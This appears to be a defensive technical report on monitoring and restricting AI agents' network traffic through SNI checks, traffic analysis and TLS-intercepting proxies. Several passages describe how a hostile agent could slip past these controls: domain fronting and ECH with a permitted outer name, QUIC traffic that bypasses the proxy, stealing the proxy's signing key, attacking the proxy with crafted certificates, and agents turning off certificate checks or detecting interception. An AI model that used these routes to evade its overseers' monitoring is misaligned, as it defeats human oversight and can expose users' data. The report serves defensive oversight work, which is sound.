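For programs that can't use a proxy, overseers may have a gateway read the server name from the SNI field of the TLS handshake. The program fills in that field, so a hostile one can write registry.npmjs.org there while connecting to an attacker's address. In TLS 1.3, the gateway can't catch this by checking the server's certificate, because the certificate is encrypted. The gateway should instead look up the name itself and connect only to an address that the lookup returns, as a CONNECT proxy already does.

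The check is less reliable for sites on content-delivery networks, where many sites share addresses. A program can open a connection that names a permitted site, then request a different site on the same network inside the encryption, a technique called domain fronting. Some networks reject requests when the two names differ, but the overseer can't see the second name without decrypting. Rules based on addresses are even weaker, since permitting one site's address permits every site that shares it.

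Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the SNI too. Its specification, by Rescorla and colleagues, became a Proposed Standard in March 2026. A content network that supports ECH publishes an encryption key through DNS. The agent's software uses this key to encrypt an inner version of its opening message, which names the real site. It then places the encrypted version inside an outer one that names only the network's shared entry point. An observer learns which network the agent is using but not which site. The security company Corrata examined real traffic for *Living with ECH* (2025), and every outer message it observed named cloudflare-ech.com.

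ECH isn't yet common enough to make SNI useless. Feisty Duck's *ECH is done but can we make it work*, a newsletter issue written soon after the standard came out, reports that the major browsers support ECH but that Cloudflare is the only supporter on the server side, though Cloudflare handles traffic for millions of websites. OpenSSL, which most servers use for encryption, had only just added support in version 4.0. Many command-line tools also use OpenSSL, so a coding agent's traffic probably still shows most server names, while an agent that uses a browser is more likely to hide some.

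A CONNECT proxy handles ECH better than a gateway that relies on SNI, because an ordinary program still gives the proxy the real name. But ECH makes deliberate evasion easier. A hostile program could ask the proxy for a permitted site, then use ECH to request another site on the same network. The name in the inner message would match the request, so the network would have no reason to reject it.

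An overseer who controls the agent's machine has several ways to respond:

- Turn ECH off through the machine's settings. Rescorla and colleagues mention this option for company-managed computers, though it depends on the software obeying the setting.
- Remove ECH keys from DNS answers. Software without a key sends the server name unencrypted. HPI's *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello* (2026), a presentation from the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany, notes that ECH's privacy depends on private DNS, so an overseer who controls lookups can largely control ECH.
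- Refuse connections whose outer name is a known ECH entry point. Software that follows the standard won't retry with the real name exposed, so the connection simply fails.
- Decrypt the connection at a proxy.

The presence of the ECH field doesn't prove that a connection is using ECH, because software that has no key may include a dummy version. The first three responses also work only on cooperative software. A hostile program can carry its own copy of the key and put a permitted name in the outer message. The standard allows servers to check that name but doesn't require them to.

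### What packet patterns can add

When an agent uses a permitted service, the sizes and timing of its packets are the main remaining evidence on the network. Traffic from language models is unusually revealing because providers often send a reply in small pieces as the model generates it. Encryption adds a fixed amount to the size of each piece, so an observer can work out its original length.

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used the sizes and timing of encrypted packets to guess the topics of conversations with language models. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. For 17 of the models, they projected that if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target topic, an observer could find between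 5% and 20% of those conversations with no false alarms.

That projection is fragile. If a classifier had wrongly flagged just one of the 11,716 unrelated questions, only about 19% of its alarms would have been correct at the 20% detection rate, not 100%. The researchers advise a conservative reading because they extrapolated from a much less imbalanced test. They also tested detection of only one topic, using single questions, whereas an agent makes long series of calls about many things. But they found that more training data improved the results, and an overseer who ran the same agents every day could collect plenty.

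OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft had deployed fixes for the leak by October 2025, after the researchers collected their data. Adding random padding to one model's replies lowered the best-known summary score for such classifiers from 97.5% to 92.9% (100% is perfect). McDonald and Bar Or thought this probably made the attack impractical with current techniques. An overseer shouldn't base monitoring on a flaw that providers are trying to fix, especially one that also lets outsiders study the organization's own conversations.

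Other studies have tried to infer broader things than a single topic:

| Study | What the observer guesses | Accuracy | Simple guessing | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* | Which of six kinds of prompt a user sent | 67% | 17% | Known model, new prompts, replies only |
| Same | Which of ten tasks a team of agents is doing | 85–86% | 10% | Same team structure in training and test |
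| Same | Which of ten tasks, after the team structure changes | 52% | 10% | Trained on one structure, tested on another |
| Li and colleagues | Which of 47 kinds of step an agent is taking | 36–46% | 25% | Addresses hidden; guessing means always answering "search" |

These results are much better than chance, but the conditions favored the observer. In the team experiments, every agent used the same small model, and the observer knew when each task began and ended and had examples of all ten. Changing only how the agents coordinated caused the drop to 52%. A real overseer would also face new models, new tools and tasks that fit none of the categories.

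Detecting misuse is harder because it's rare. In Li and colleagues' tests, Deep Fingerprinting, one of the better methods, caught 17 of 20 malicious runs and wrongly flagged 2 of 189 harmless ones. Harmful runs were much rarer in Anthropic's first review, at about one in 23,500, so a detector with the same false positive rate would have raised about 250 false alarms for every harmful run. Two mistakes are too few to measure that rate precisely, but it would have to be far lower for the alarms to be useful on their own.

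An overseer with a destination log can at least separate out the traffic to the model provider. When Li and colleagues gave eight methods only that traffic instead of all the traffic, the methods' accuracy at identifying the type of task rose by about 5.6 percentage points on average.

The classifiers would also need regular maintenance. *The Colossus with Feet of Clay* (2026) explains that new key exchanges designed to resist quantum computers can change the traffic features these classifiers rely on. Canale and Soulis add that the overseer needs separately trained models for different agents and providers, and gets only a probable answer that doesn't identify the program or user responsible. Guessing the subject of someone's conversation from packet sizes also intrudes on their privacy, and a wrong guess can attribute to them a conversation they never had.

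## How a proxy decrypts an agent's traffic

To read an agent's requests and replies on the network, an overseer has to replace the agent's one encrypted connection with two, one from the agent to a proxy and one from the proxy to the real server. The data is readable at the proxy. This technique, called TLS interception, is also available commercially. Google Cloud's *TLS inspection overview* describes a proxy that sets up the two connections so that customers can write rules about the full path and headers of a request.

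### The procedure in order

In the sample session, the agent uploaded a settings file to GitHub. With an intercepting proxy in place, the upload would go as follows.

1. Before the session, the overseer creates a certificate authority, which consists of a private key for signing certificates and a root certificate for checking the signatures.
2. The overseer installs the root certificate in the agent's environment. Programs there will now accept any certificate signed with that key, for any website.
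3. The agent's software asks the proxy for a tunnel to api.github.com:443. An ordinary proxy would start copying bytes to GitHub, but an intercepting proxy answers the TLS handshake itself.
4. The proxy issues a certificate for api.github.com and signs it with the authority's key. The agent's software finds that the certificate leads back to a trusted root, and completes the handshake.
5. The agent's software sends its request. The proxy decrypts it and can read the method and path (PUT /repos/acme-data/importer/contents/config/settings.yml), the headers and the body.
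6. The proxy applies the overseer's rules, which may permit the request, refuse it or change it.
7. If the rules permit the request, the proxy opens its own TLS connection to the real api.github.com.
8. The proxy checks GitHub's genuine certificate, encrypts the request again and forwards it. GitHub's reply comes back through the same two connections.

The agent's software no longer receives GitHub's certificate, so it can't detect an impostor if the proxy does the last check badly.

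The authority's private key also needs protection, since anyone who obtains it can impersonate any website to programs that trust the authority. GitHub's *SSL Bump* documents an optional decryption feature in a firewall for coding agents. The firewall creates a new authority for each session, valid for at most a day and trusted only by the agent's container. The firewall deletes the key when the session ends, although an abrupt shutdown can leave it behind. Microsandbox, a tool for running programs in isolation, keeps one authority on the machine by default and reuses it for every sandbox, so a key stolen during one session would still work against later ones.

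GitHub advises against using SSL Bump with untrusted code or AI agents, even though the firewall is meant for agents. This is probably because the proxy's key is stored in a temporary folder on the same machine, where an agent that escaped its container could read it. An overseer who expects an agent to attack its sandbox should keep the proxy and its key on another machine.

Interception is easy to spot from inside the sandbox. In a workshop on Docker's sandbox tool, Collabnix connected to paste.ee, a text-sharing site that the sandbox's policy blocked. It received a certificate for paste.ee that named the organization as "GoProxy untrusted MITM proxy Inc". The proxy then returned a 403 error without contacting the site. The same connection from outside the sandbox showed the site's usual certificate. An agent that examines certificates, as Claude Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's tests, could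 detect the interception.

### Programs that don't trust the proxy

The root certificate may have to be installed in several places, because the operating system has one list of trusted roots and many language runtimes and programs have their own. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, by simedw, an engineer at the AI company V7, lists five environment variables that V7 sets so that Python, Node.js, curl and other common software will accept its certificate authority. Even a single program can need several fixes. *Codex CLI Behind TLS-Inspecting Proxies* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that OpenAI's command-line coding agent handled certificates separately for logging in, calling the API and streaming replies until version 0.129.0 brought these together.

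A program that lacks the proxy's root certificate usually fails with an obvious error. In a Docker forum thread, *Docker MCP Toolkit inside Docker Sandbox*, an agent's tool for searching Amazon's documentation failed with the message "self-signed certificate in certificate chain" because it ran in a container that didn't trust the sandbox's proxy. The agent then used web search, which worked. The user concluded that the network policy was fine, but the search may have run on the model provider's servers, in which case it didn't test the policy.

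Agents can also suppress the error by turning off certificate checking, which in Python takes only the setting verify=False. simedw calls this the tempting fix and says agents are very good at finding such fixes. Disabling the check may not let the agent bypass the proxy, but the setting can end up in code the agent writes. When that code runs elsewhere, without a proxy to check certificates for it, it will accept an impostor server's certificate.

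Some settings replace a program's trusted roots, while others add to them. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes how this difference affects Hermes, the company's agent. Inside the sandbox, Python and curl trust only the proxy's certificate authority, so they would reject a real server's certificate on a direct connection. The usual Node.js setting adds the proxy's authority to the existing roots, so a Node.js program could still complete a handshake directly with the real server. Nous Research uses a second setting to make Node.js follow the restricted list, but code that supplies its own roots can bypass it. V7 doesn't have this problem, because its firewall drops all traffic from the sandbox that isn't addressed to the proxy.

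Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes interception in the sandboxes used to train and test Beam, a large model built for coding and other agent work. Beam's main training run produced more than 100 million task attempts in four weeks. Agents needed the network to install software and use services, but with unrestricted access they could have harmed outside systems, overloaded them with requests or found ways to score well without doing the task.

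Each of Reflection's sandboxes has a component that drops forbidden traffic and sends the rest through CONNECT tunnels to a shared service. The tunnels carry the sandbox's identity, so the service can log requests by sandbox. It can also send package requests to internal copies of the registries. To support interception, Reflection added its root certificate to the trust stores of the operating system and particular runtimes, and configured the common package managers to use it. Programs with their own trust stores needed further work, and interception still did not work with strict certificate pinning.

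Reflection gives no failure rates, but its account is consistent with the lower rates. It also makes the `verify=False` problem look more serious. If a model is rewarded for finishing tasks in an environment where certificate errors are common, and turning off the certificate check is the quickest fix, training could reinforce the habit of turning it off.

### Pinned certificates

A program that pins certificates accepts only particular certificates or keys for a server, even if the machine trusts others. It rejects the proxy's certificate, so the connection fails. Installing the proxy's root certificate in more places doesn't help, because the program doesn't rely on the list of trusted roots.

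Chrome and Firefox have built-in pins for some websites, but both work behind intercepting proxies because they skip the pin check when a certificate leads back to a root that a user or administrator installed. Browser makers use pins mainly to catch public certificate authorities that issue a certificate to the wrong party. Pins offer little protection against someone who can install a root, because that person usually controls the machine and could alter the browser too.

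Other programs make this exception only if their developers wrote it in. An agent's browser may therefore open a site normally while a pinned command-line tool on the same machine, with the same root installed, refuses to connect to it. An overseer who tests interception only in a browser will miss this problem.

### Traffic that misses the proxy

QUIC is the protocol that carries HTTP/3, the latest version of HTTP. It runs over UDP, while an ordinary web proxy handles only TCP connections. If the network lets UDP out, a program that uses QUIC can reach a server without going through the proxy. Unlike a missing root or a pinned certificate, this causes no error, and the program's requests do not appear in the log.

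The usual solution is to block UDP. V7's firewall drops it, and Docker blocks outgoing UDP from its sandboxes by default. Most programs then fall back to an older version of HTTP over TCP, which the proxy can decrypt. GitHub's SSL Bump supports HTTP/1.1 and HTTP/2 but not HTTP/3. Software that works only over QUIC stops working.

Some failures come from how the proxy handles traffic rather than from certificates. When a model provider's connection dropped partway through a streamed reply, V7's proxy closed its connection to the agent, and Anthropic's software waited forever for the next piece. The proxy now sends an error message before closing. Claude Code also hung at startup when it received unexpected answers to its first few requests, so the proxy now rejects them immediately. An overseer should test whole tasks, since a proxy that connects successfully may still fail to deliver a long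 streamed reply intact.

### Why decrypt at all?

Overseers decrypt traffic for several reasons, and some require much less access than others.

| Reason | What the proxy has to examine | What the overseer has to store |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict methods and paths | Method and path | No traffic |
| Add credentials | The part of the request that carries the key | The real keys, but no traffic |
| Keep an audit log | Whatever the log will record | The log, with or without bodies |
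| Scan bodies | Full requests, responses or both | Nothing if the proxy only blocks, but usually flagged content for review |

Method and path rules partly solve the problem of servers that host many people's accounts. With SSL Bump, an overseer can allow github.com/myorg/* and block the rest of GitHub, so an agent can't push files to a stranger's repository. The proxy checks each request against the rule in memory and can discard the request right after forwarding or refusing it.

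OpenAI's proxy for Codex, its coding agent, can also decrypt traffic. OpenAI's user documentation, *Agent approvals & security* and *Permissions*, explains how to allow or deny destinations. The README for the proxy's source code, *codex-network-proxy*, describes the decryption setting, which is off by default. The proxy's "limited" mode allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods meant for reading. The proxy can't read the method of an HTTPS request without decrypting it, so limited mode blocks all HTTPS requests when decryption is off.

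Some versions of the README also describe "hooks", which are rules for requests to a particular host. Once a host has hooks, the proxy refuses any request to it that matches none of them. A hook can check a request's method, path, query and headers but not yet its body, so it can't distinguish two MCP tool calls that go to the same address with the same headers.

Allowing only reading methods doesn't prevent leaks, because an agent can put a password in the address of a GET request, and whoever runs the server can read it. Limited mode therefore still needs a good allowlist. WebSockets, which are long-lived connections that carry messages in both directions, are another gap. GitHub's firewall applies its path rules to the request that opens the connection, not to the messages that follow.

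### Keeping credentials away from the agent

An agent normally holds the keys to the services it uses, and an attacker could plant text that tricks the agent into sending them out. A decrypting proxy can prevent this by holding the keys itself and adding the right one to each request after it leaves the sandbox.

Nous Research puts a placeholder in the sandbox setting where software would normally read the real key. When the agent calls OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many models, its request includes the placeholder. The proxy checks that OpenRouter is on the allowlist, decrypts the request and replaces the placeholder in the authorization header with the real key. It then encrypts the request again and sends it on. An attacker who steals everything in the sandbox gets a placeholder that works only through the proxy.

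An agent that holds only a placeholder can still use the real key while it's running. If the key allows someone to delete a database, so does the placeholder, and the overseer needs other rules to prevent that. The proxy should also add each key only to requests for the service it belongs to. Otherwise an agent could send the placeholder to another permitted server, which would receive the real key.

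This method doesn't work with every service. Software that calls Amazon's cloud uses a secret key to calculate a signature for each request, so the request contains no key for the proxy to replace. The method has a similar problem with Google's Vertex AI, where software uses a credentials file to obtain temporary access. If the agent has credentials for either service, Nous Research's software warns the overseer but still starts the proxy, leaving the real secrets in the sandbox.

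Replacing keys can also stop an agent from using someone else's account. V7's sample code overwrites whatever key the agent sends to Anthropic. An example in the Codex README removes the authorization header from certain GitHub requests and inserts the overseer's own. The proxy can do this without storing traffic, but it holds all the real keys, which makes it a more attractive target for attackers.

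### Logging requests without their bodies

A proxy that decrypts everything can still keep only a request-level log, like the one in the sample session. With SSL Bump turned on, GitHub's firewall records full web addresses, but not bodies unless the overseer chooses to. Full addresses can also contain secrets. For example, Google's Gemini service accepts an API key after a question mark in the address. An overseer can avoid storing such keys by cutting each address at the question mark, or by logging the request before the proxy replaces the placeholder. Paths can also include a customer's name or an account number, which the overseer may need to remove.

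OpenAI chose to log less. The audit events described in the Codex README include the host, port, method (when available) and whether the proxy allowed the request, but omit the full address, path and query. A reviewer could see that the agent sent a PUT request to GitHub but not which repository it changed. OpenAI also keeps logs from the agent software to help explain the agent's behavior.

Whoever monitors the log should check that the proxy is writing to it. In the version of the proxy that Nous Research currently installs, audit.log is an empty file reserved for a future release. The request records go to iron-proxy.log, so an alarm set on audit.log would never go off.

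Scanning bodies requires the most access. V7's proxy can read and rewrite whole requests and responses. V7 uses this to block writes to private repositories while allowing reads from public ones, and to count the model usage it bills to customers. A body scanner that only blocks requests doesn't have to store anything. But reviewers need to see the flagged requests to judge whether the flags were correct, so the overseer might keep those bodies briefly and discard the rest.

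### Decrypting only some destinations

An overseer can also decrypt connections to some servers and leave the rest encrypted. The proxy decides whether to decrypt a connection based on the server name in the tunnel request or the TLS handshake, both of which it can read without decrypting anything. Docker's experimental network policies for its sandboxes decrypt by default and let the overseer list exceptions, mainly for programs that pin certificates. The proxy forwards the encrypted bytes of excepted connections without reading them. It still checks the host and port, but it can't add credentials or detect domain fronting.

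The overseer can also choose which connections to decrypt based on the reason for decrypting. According to Varlock's *Docker Sandboxes*, Docker's newer sandbox tool decrypts connections to the hosts for which it adds credentials. In the sample session, the overseer could decrypt only api.github.com, where the path shows whose repository the agent is changing. Connections to the documentation site and the model provider could stay encrypted, which would keep the developer's source code and instructions out of the proxy, but the overseer would miss any instructions planted in the documentation page. Some destinations, such as banking and health services, may need exemptions for legal reasons.

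These products show how separate the decisions about decrypting, restricting and recording can be:

| Proxy | When it decrypts | What its rules can use | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker, experimental policies | By default, except for listed hosts | Host, port and network address | Host, rule, last contact and number of requests |
| GitHub | When the overseer turns on SSL Bump | Host and path | Full addresses, without bodies by default |
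| *codex-network-proxy* | When the overseer turns on decryption | Host, method, path, query and headers | Host, port, method and decision |
| Nous Research | For permitted hosts, once the overseer enables the proxy | Host | Permitted connections, key replacements and refusals |

Docker's policies are the clearest example, because the proxy decrypts most traffic but logs it only at the host level. An overseer reading that log might not realize that the proxy had access to far more. Judging how exposed the traffic is requires knowing where it gets decrypted as well as what the log contains.

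Even a proxy that decrypts traffic to only one destination usually requires the agent's machine to trust the proxy's root certificate for every website. Anyone who controls the certificate's private key and can get between the agent and a server could intercept the agent's other connections too. An overseer can reduce this risk by issuing a root certificate that is valid only for listed domains, but not all programs enforce that limit.

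## How interception has weakened connections

An intercepting proxy checks the server's certificate for the agent and chooses the encryption for the part of the connection that crosses the internet. A mistake in either job can expose the agent's traffic without the agent noticing. Most of the evidence on how well proxies do these jobs comes from tests between 2015 and 2018 of antivirus programs and corporate appliances, many of which did very badly. Proxies for agent sandboxes can use newer software, which fixes some but not all of the old faults.

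### Detecting a proxy from its handshake

The largest study, by Durumeric and colleagues, detected interception from the server's side. A browser identifies itself in a request header called the User-Agent, which a proxy usually passes on unchanged. But the proxy's software sends its own ClientHello, and the encryption methods and optional features listed in it differ from program to program. If the header names Firefox but the ClientHello lists methods that Firefox has never supported, a proxy has probably replaced the connection. For example, no major browser had ever supported an optional feature called Heartbeat, but 82% of the intercepted connections offered it.

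The method misses proxies that copy the browser's list. It can also mistake a script that poses as a browser for a real browser behind a proxy.

The researchers examined 7.75 billion handshakes from 2015 and 2016 and found that proxies had intercepted 4.0% of connections to Firefox's update servers, 6.2% of connections to a group of popular shopping sites, and 10.9% of US connections to Cloudflare, a large content-delivery network. Two earlier studies had put the rate at 0.2% and 0.4%. The Cloudflare figure is the least certain. It was initially 31%, probably because the traffic included many scripts with false browser names, and fell to 10.9% after the researchers removed suspicious handshakes and kept only large US networks that mainly serve ordinary users.

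To find out what interception did to security, they graded each connection:

- A: as secure and fast as a modern browser's connection
- B: settings that aren't ideal, but no known attack works
- C: open to a known attack, or offering RC4, an old cipher with known weaknesses
- F: severely broken, so that an attacker between the proxy and the server could read the traffic

A product got an F if it accepted false certificates or offered ciphers that attackers can easily break. For each intercepted connection, the researchers compared the grade of the browser named in the header with the grade of the handshake that reached the server.

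| Intercepted connections | More secure | Less secure | Severely broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox updates | 0.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% |
| Shopping sites, all | 4.1% | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| Shopping sites, through middleboxes | 0.9% | 62.3% | 58.1% |
| Cloudflare | 14.0% | 45.3% | 16.0% |

The paper's introduction gives higher shares of weakened connections: 97% for Firefox, 32% for the shopping sites and 54% for Cloudflare. The table uses the lower numbers from the detailed results, which match the text of the results section.

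Middleboxes, appliances that inspect traffic for a whole organization, are the closest match to a proxy that an employer might put in front of its agents. Nearly all of their severely broken (F) connections came from browsers that would have earned an A or a B without interception. The researchers identified middleboxes by headers that only some of them add to requests, so the sample may not be representative. An F shows only that an attacker could have read the connection.

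Old phones explain part of the Firefox result. About 22% of the intercepted Firefox connections matched the default settings of an encryption library on Android 4, which still offered broken ciphers. Interception usually made connections more secure only when the browser was out of date and the proxy offered better encryption.

The researchers also installed 12 middleboxes and tested their default settings. Eleven weakened connections, and five did so severely, two because of broken ciphers and three because of bad certificate checks. The exception, from Blue Coat, offered servers the same ciphers the browser had offered. Among 20 antivirus, parental-control and similar products for personal computers, 18 weakened connections and 10 did so severely.

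Many manufacturers didn't reply when the researchers reported these faults. Several said that secure configuration was the customer's responsibility and that they wouldn't change their defaults.

### Stolen keys and false certificates

Many sandbox proxies run on the same machine as the agent, much as antivirus software runs on the machine it protects. In *Killed by Proxy*, de Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan (2016) tested 14 antivirus and parental-control products for Windows and found that all of them weakened TLS in some way. Four let an attacker on the network impersonate any website as soon as they were installed, and two more did once the user turned on filtering of encrypted traffic.

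Some faults appeared only later in a product's life. One antivirus program accepted every certificate after its license expired, and it couldn't download the fixed version without a license. One parental-control program left its root certificate behind when the user uninstalled it. Since the program used the same root certificate on every machine, the user remained exposed to anyone who had extracted the key.

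The researchers also considered an attacker who could run programs on the machine but had no administrator rights, much like a hostile coding agent. Several products encrypted their signing keys, but a product has to decrypt its key to use it, so the means of decrypting it must be on the machine. In one method, the researchers extracted all the readable text from the program's files and tried each piece as the passphrase. Without administrator rights, they defeated both of the main protections they encountered. An overseer therefore shouldn't count on hiding or encrypting a key on a machine where the agent can read the product's files.

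Corporate appliances had similar faults. Waked, Mannan and Youssef put 13 of them through 32 certificate tests on default settings and examined how the appliances stored their keys (*The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances*, 2018).

- Four appliances checked no certificates by default. One of these still checked none after the researchers turned checking on.
- Three used the same signing key in every copy of the product. Anyone who installed a trial version could extract the key and use it against other customers who had kept the default.
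- Eleven accepted certificates signed with MD5, an outdated hash function that makes forgery possible.
- Ten accepted revoked certificates, which the issuer has withdrawn, for instance because someone stole the private key.
- On seven, any account on the appliance could read the file that held the signing key. Six of these files were unencrypted. Trend Micro had encrypted the seventh with the passphrase "trend", which the researchers guessed using a dictionary.

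Some appliances also hid websites' weak keys from the browser. Four accepted website certificates with 512-bit keys, which attackers can crack, and then gave the browser a new certificate with a 2048-bit key. A browser or agent that examined the new certificate would have found nothing wrong with it.

### What TLS 1.3 and newer libraries fixed

TLS 1.3, published in 2018, removed many of the options behind proxies' C and F grades. A TLS 1.3 connection can't use RC4 or the even weaker "export" ciphers, which date from a time when US rules limited the strength of exported encryption. Encryption libraries have also dropped the worst ciphers from their defaults. OpenSSL had just begun doing so when Durumeric and colleagues wrote their paper.

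Nearly two-thirds of the middlebox connections in the study offered export ciphers. These ciphers probably account for most of the 58.1% of connections that were severely broken, so that figure is a poor guide to the security of a proxy built on a current library.

TLS 1.3 doesn't help if the proxy accepts false certificates. Three of the five middleboxes that failed severely in 2016 had bad certificate checks, and they could have failed in the same way with the new protocol.

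Similar faults have appeared since. In October 2024, Bitdefender (2024) disclosed that the HTTPS scanner in its Total Security product trusted certificates signed with MD5 and SHA-1, another outdated hash function. Bitdefender separately reported that the scanner also trusted some certificates that websites had signed themselves. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-6057* (2024), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a third fault, which affected how the scanner checked certificates signed with DSA, an older algorithm. Each fault let an attacker on the network impersonate any website. Researchers had been warning about such mistakes in interception products for most of a decade.

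The most relevant recent tests cover software that overseers use for agents. In *On the Evaluation of X.509 Certificate Processing in Transport Layer Security Interceptors* (2024), Berbecaru, Sisinni and Simone defined 49 certificate tests and ran them in 2022 on two antivirus products and two open-source proxies, Squid and mitmproxy. Squid's interception option, ssl_bump, has a name much like that of the decryption feature in GitHub's agent firewall.

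Both open-source proxies did far better than the appliances from 2018. They rejected certificates that were self-signed, came from an unknown authority, weren't yet valid or named the wrong website. However, both accepted revoked certificates and certificates issued by a revoked intermediate authority. They also accepted a certificate valid for 50 years, although industry rules limited certificates from public authorities to 398 days.

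These laboratory tests show how products handle faulty certificates, but they don't measure how much interception weakens real traffic today. *Inside Certificate Chains Beyond Public Issuers* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found 42.75 million intercepted connections in a year of traffic at a university, about 95% of them due to security and network companies such as Zscaler and Fortinet. But the traffic dates from 2020 and 2021, and the researchers did not grade the security of the intercepted connections. Nobody seems to have repeated the grading by Durumeric and colleagues on recent traffic, or to have graded the proxies sold for agent sandboxes.

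### Does the harm carry over to agents?

Interception probably weakens security less for a coding agent that uses command-line programs than for a person or an agent using a browser. Browsers add their own checks to those in TLS. Chrome and Firefox, for example, come with lists of revoked certificates. Durumeric and colleagues point out that these checks are in the browser's code, not in TLS libraries, and none of the proxies they tested did them. Programs such as curl, and Python scripts, rely mainly on a library, so they usually have fewer of these checks to lose.

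A good proxy can even make some connections safer, for instance when an agent works in a container with old software or has turned off certificate checking.

The proxy has to decide for itself whether to accept a certificate, though. In four of Berbecaru and colleagues' tests, the certificate named the right website only in an outdated field, and the Squid proxy left the decision to the browser. A browser would refuse such a certificate or show a warning, but a script with certificate checking turned off would accept it and connect.

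Warnings are also a poor safeguard for agents. The two antivirus products often warned the user but let the connection continue. Waked and colleagues found that the error pages from Sophos and Trend Micro let the user go to the site anyway. A person might stop and think, but an agent could easily treat the page as an obstacle to finishing its task. A proxy for agents should refuse the connection, with no way to override the refusal.

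Even when the proxy makes every check correctly, the agent itself can't examine the real server's certificate. CISA's *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security* (2017), an alert from the US government's computer emergency team, warns about this limit. An agent asked to find out who issued a website's certificate, or whether it uses a strong enough key, would examine the proxy's substitute certificate instead. For such sites, the overseer should leave the traffic encrypted or give the agent another way to get the information.

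### One machine with all the secrets

Even with better encryption software, an intercepting proxy has its signing key, readable traffic and often the agents' real credentials in one place.

The risk from holding readable traffic in a proxy depends on where the proxy runs. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026) describes Stork, a research proxy that runs on the user's computer, and argues that the readable traffic in Stork's memory adds little risk, because an attacker who controls the proxy probably controls the whole computer and could read the content anyway.

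That argument is reasonable for one proxy on one person's computer, but not for a proxy that serves many agents. Suppose a company runs 200 agents in separate sandboxes. Without interception, an attacker who breaks into one sandbox gets that agent's data. If all 200 agents send their traffic through the same decrypting proxy, an attacker who breaks into the proxy gets data from all of them.

| What the attacker gets | What the attacker can do | What limits the damage |
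|---|---|---|
| The signing key | Impersonate websites to any agent that trusts the root, if the attacker can also get between the agent and the server | A new key for each session |
| The stored credentials | Use the company's accounts, possibly from anywhere | Narrow permissions and quick replacement |
| Control of the proxy | Read and change all the traffic it decrypts | Decrypting fewer destinations |
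| The logs | Read whatever the overseer kept | Not keeping bodies |

Changing traffic could do more damage than reading it. An attacker who controlled the proxy could add instructions to any page an agent reads. If the proxy also decrypts the connection to the model provider, the attacker could alter the model's replies, including the tool calls that the agent's software carries out. The attacker could then run commands in every sandbox behind the proxy without getting a model to issue them. The agents' software would accept the altered replies as genuine because they would arrive over a trusted connection. The overseer can avoid the risk of altered replies by leaving the connection to the model provider encrypted.

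A decrypting proxy is also easier to break into than one that only opens tunnels, because it has to interpret certificates, requests and replies, some of them from strangers. Durumeric and colleagues mention a flaw in Avast's antivirus software that let attackers run their own code by presenting a specially made certificate. A hostile agent could try the same attack by connecting through the proxy to a server with such a certificate. This is plausible, since OpenAI's models have already escaped a sandbox through a previously unknown flaw. The proxy should therefore check the allowlist before it contacts the outside server, so that an agent can't choose which certificates the proxy reads.

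An overseer whose company already intercepts employees' traffic should also find out whether the agents' traffic will pass through both the company's proxy and the sandbox's. If it does, there will be two signing keys to protect and two places where an attacker can read the data. The sandbox proxy will see the company proxy's certificates instead of the real servers', so it won't be able to check the real ones.

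### Proxies without post-quantum key exchange

A large enough quantum computer could break the key exchange that most encrypted connections have traditionally used. No such computer exists yet, but an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once one is built. Post-quantum key exchange is designed to prevent this. Browsers and servers usually combine it with an older method, so an attacker would have to break both.

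When a proxy intercepts a connection, the proxy's software determines whether the part that crosses the internet is protected by post-quantum key exchange. If the agent's browser supports post-quantum key exchange but the proxy doesn't, interception removes the protection from the part that outsiders are most likely to record. A proxy might also support it only on the agent's side, in which case the agent would see a post-quantum connection even though the traffic crossed the internet without one.

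Interception can also help here. OpenSSL and the standard library of Go, a language often used for network software, added the new key exchange in 2025. A proxy built on a current version of either can provide it to an agent whose software is several years old, as long as the destination server supports it too.

The question became more urgent in December 2026. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that AI companies had told US agencies about discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies said the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that those operators already faced a January 1 deadline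 under NSA rules. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also called for a faster move.

The NSA's deadline doesn't apply to most companies that run agents. But a company that updates all its agents and not the proxy gains little, because the proxy makes the connections to the outside world.

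Otto describes the ability to change algorithms quickly as the real measure of readiness, because researchers expect attacks to improve. A shared proxy can make such changes easier, because one update changes the outside connections of every agent behind it. An appliance that its manufacturer no longer updates makes them harder. An overseer who has to use one could exempt the most sensitive destinations from decryption, starting with the model provider, so that the agent's own software negotiates the key exchange directly with the server.

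### Testing a proxy

The US government has recommended testing and managing these products for years. CISA's 2017 alert sets a minimum standard that uses badssl.com, a website with deliberately faulty servers. If a program's direct connection to the site fails because of a bad certificate, its connection through the proxy should fail too. CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019) encouraged administrators to apply the NSA's guidance on the risks of TLS inspection.

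The overseer should run the tests from inside the sandbox, using the programs that the agent uses, and repeat each test over a direct connection for comparison. The test servers have to be on the allowlist during the tests. Otherwise the proxy will refuse every connection because of its destination, and a proxy that never checks certificates will seem to pass.

1. **Confirm that the proxy is decrypting.** Connect to a test server that has a valid certificate. The connection should succeed, and the certificate that arrives in the sandbox should come from the proxy's authority. If it comes from a public authority, the proxy isn't decrypting the connection, and the remaining tests won't reveal anything about it. Ports are a common cause. Waked and colleagues had to add nine unusual ports to the list of those that the appliances intercepted, because badssl.com and another test site use them.

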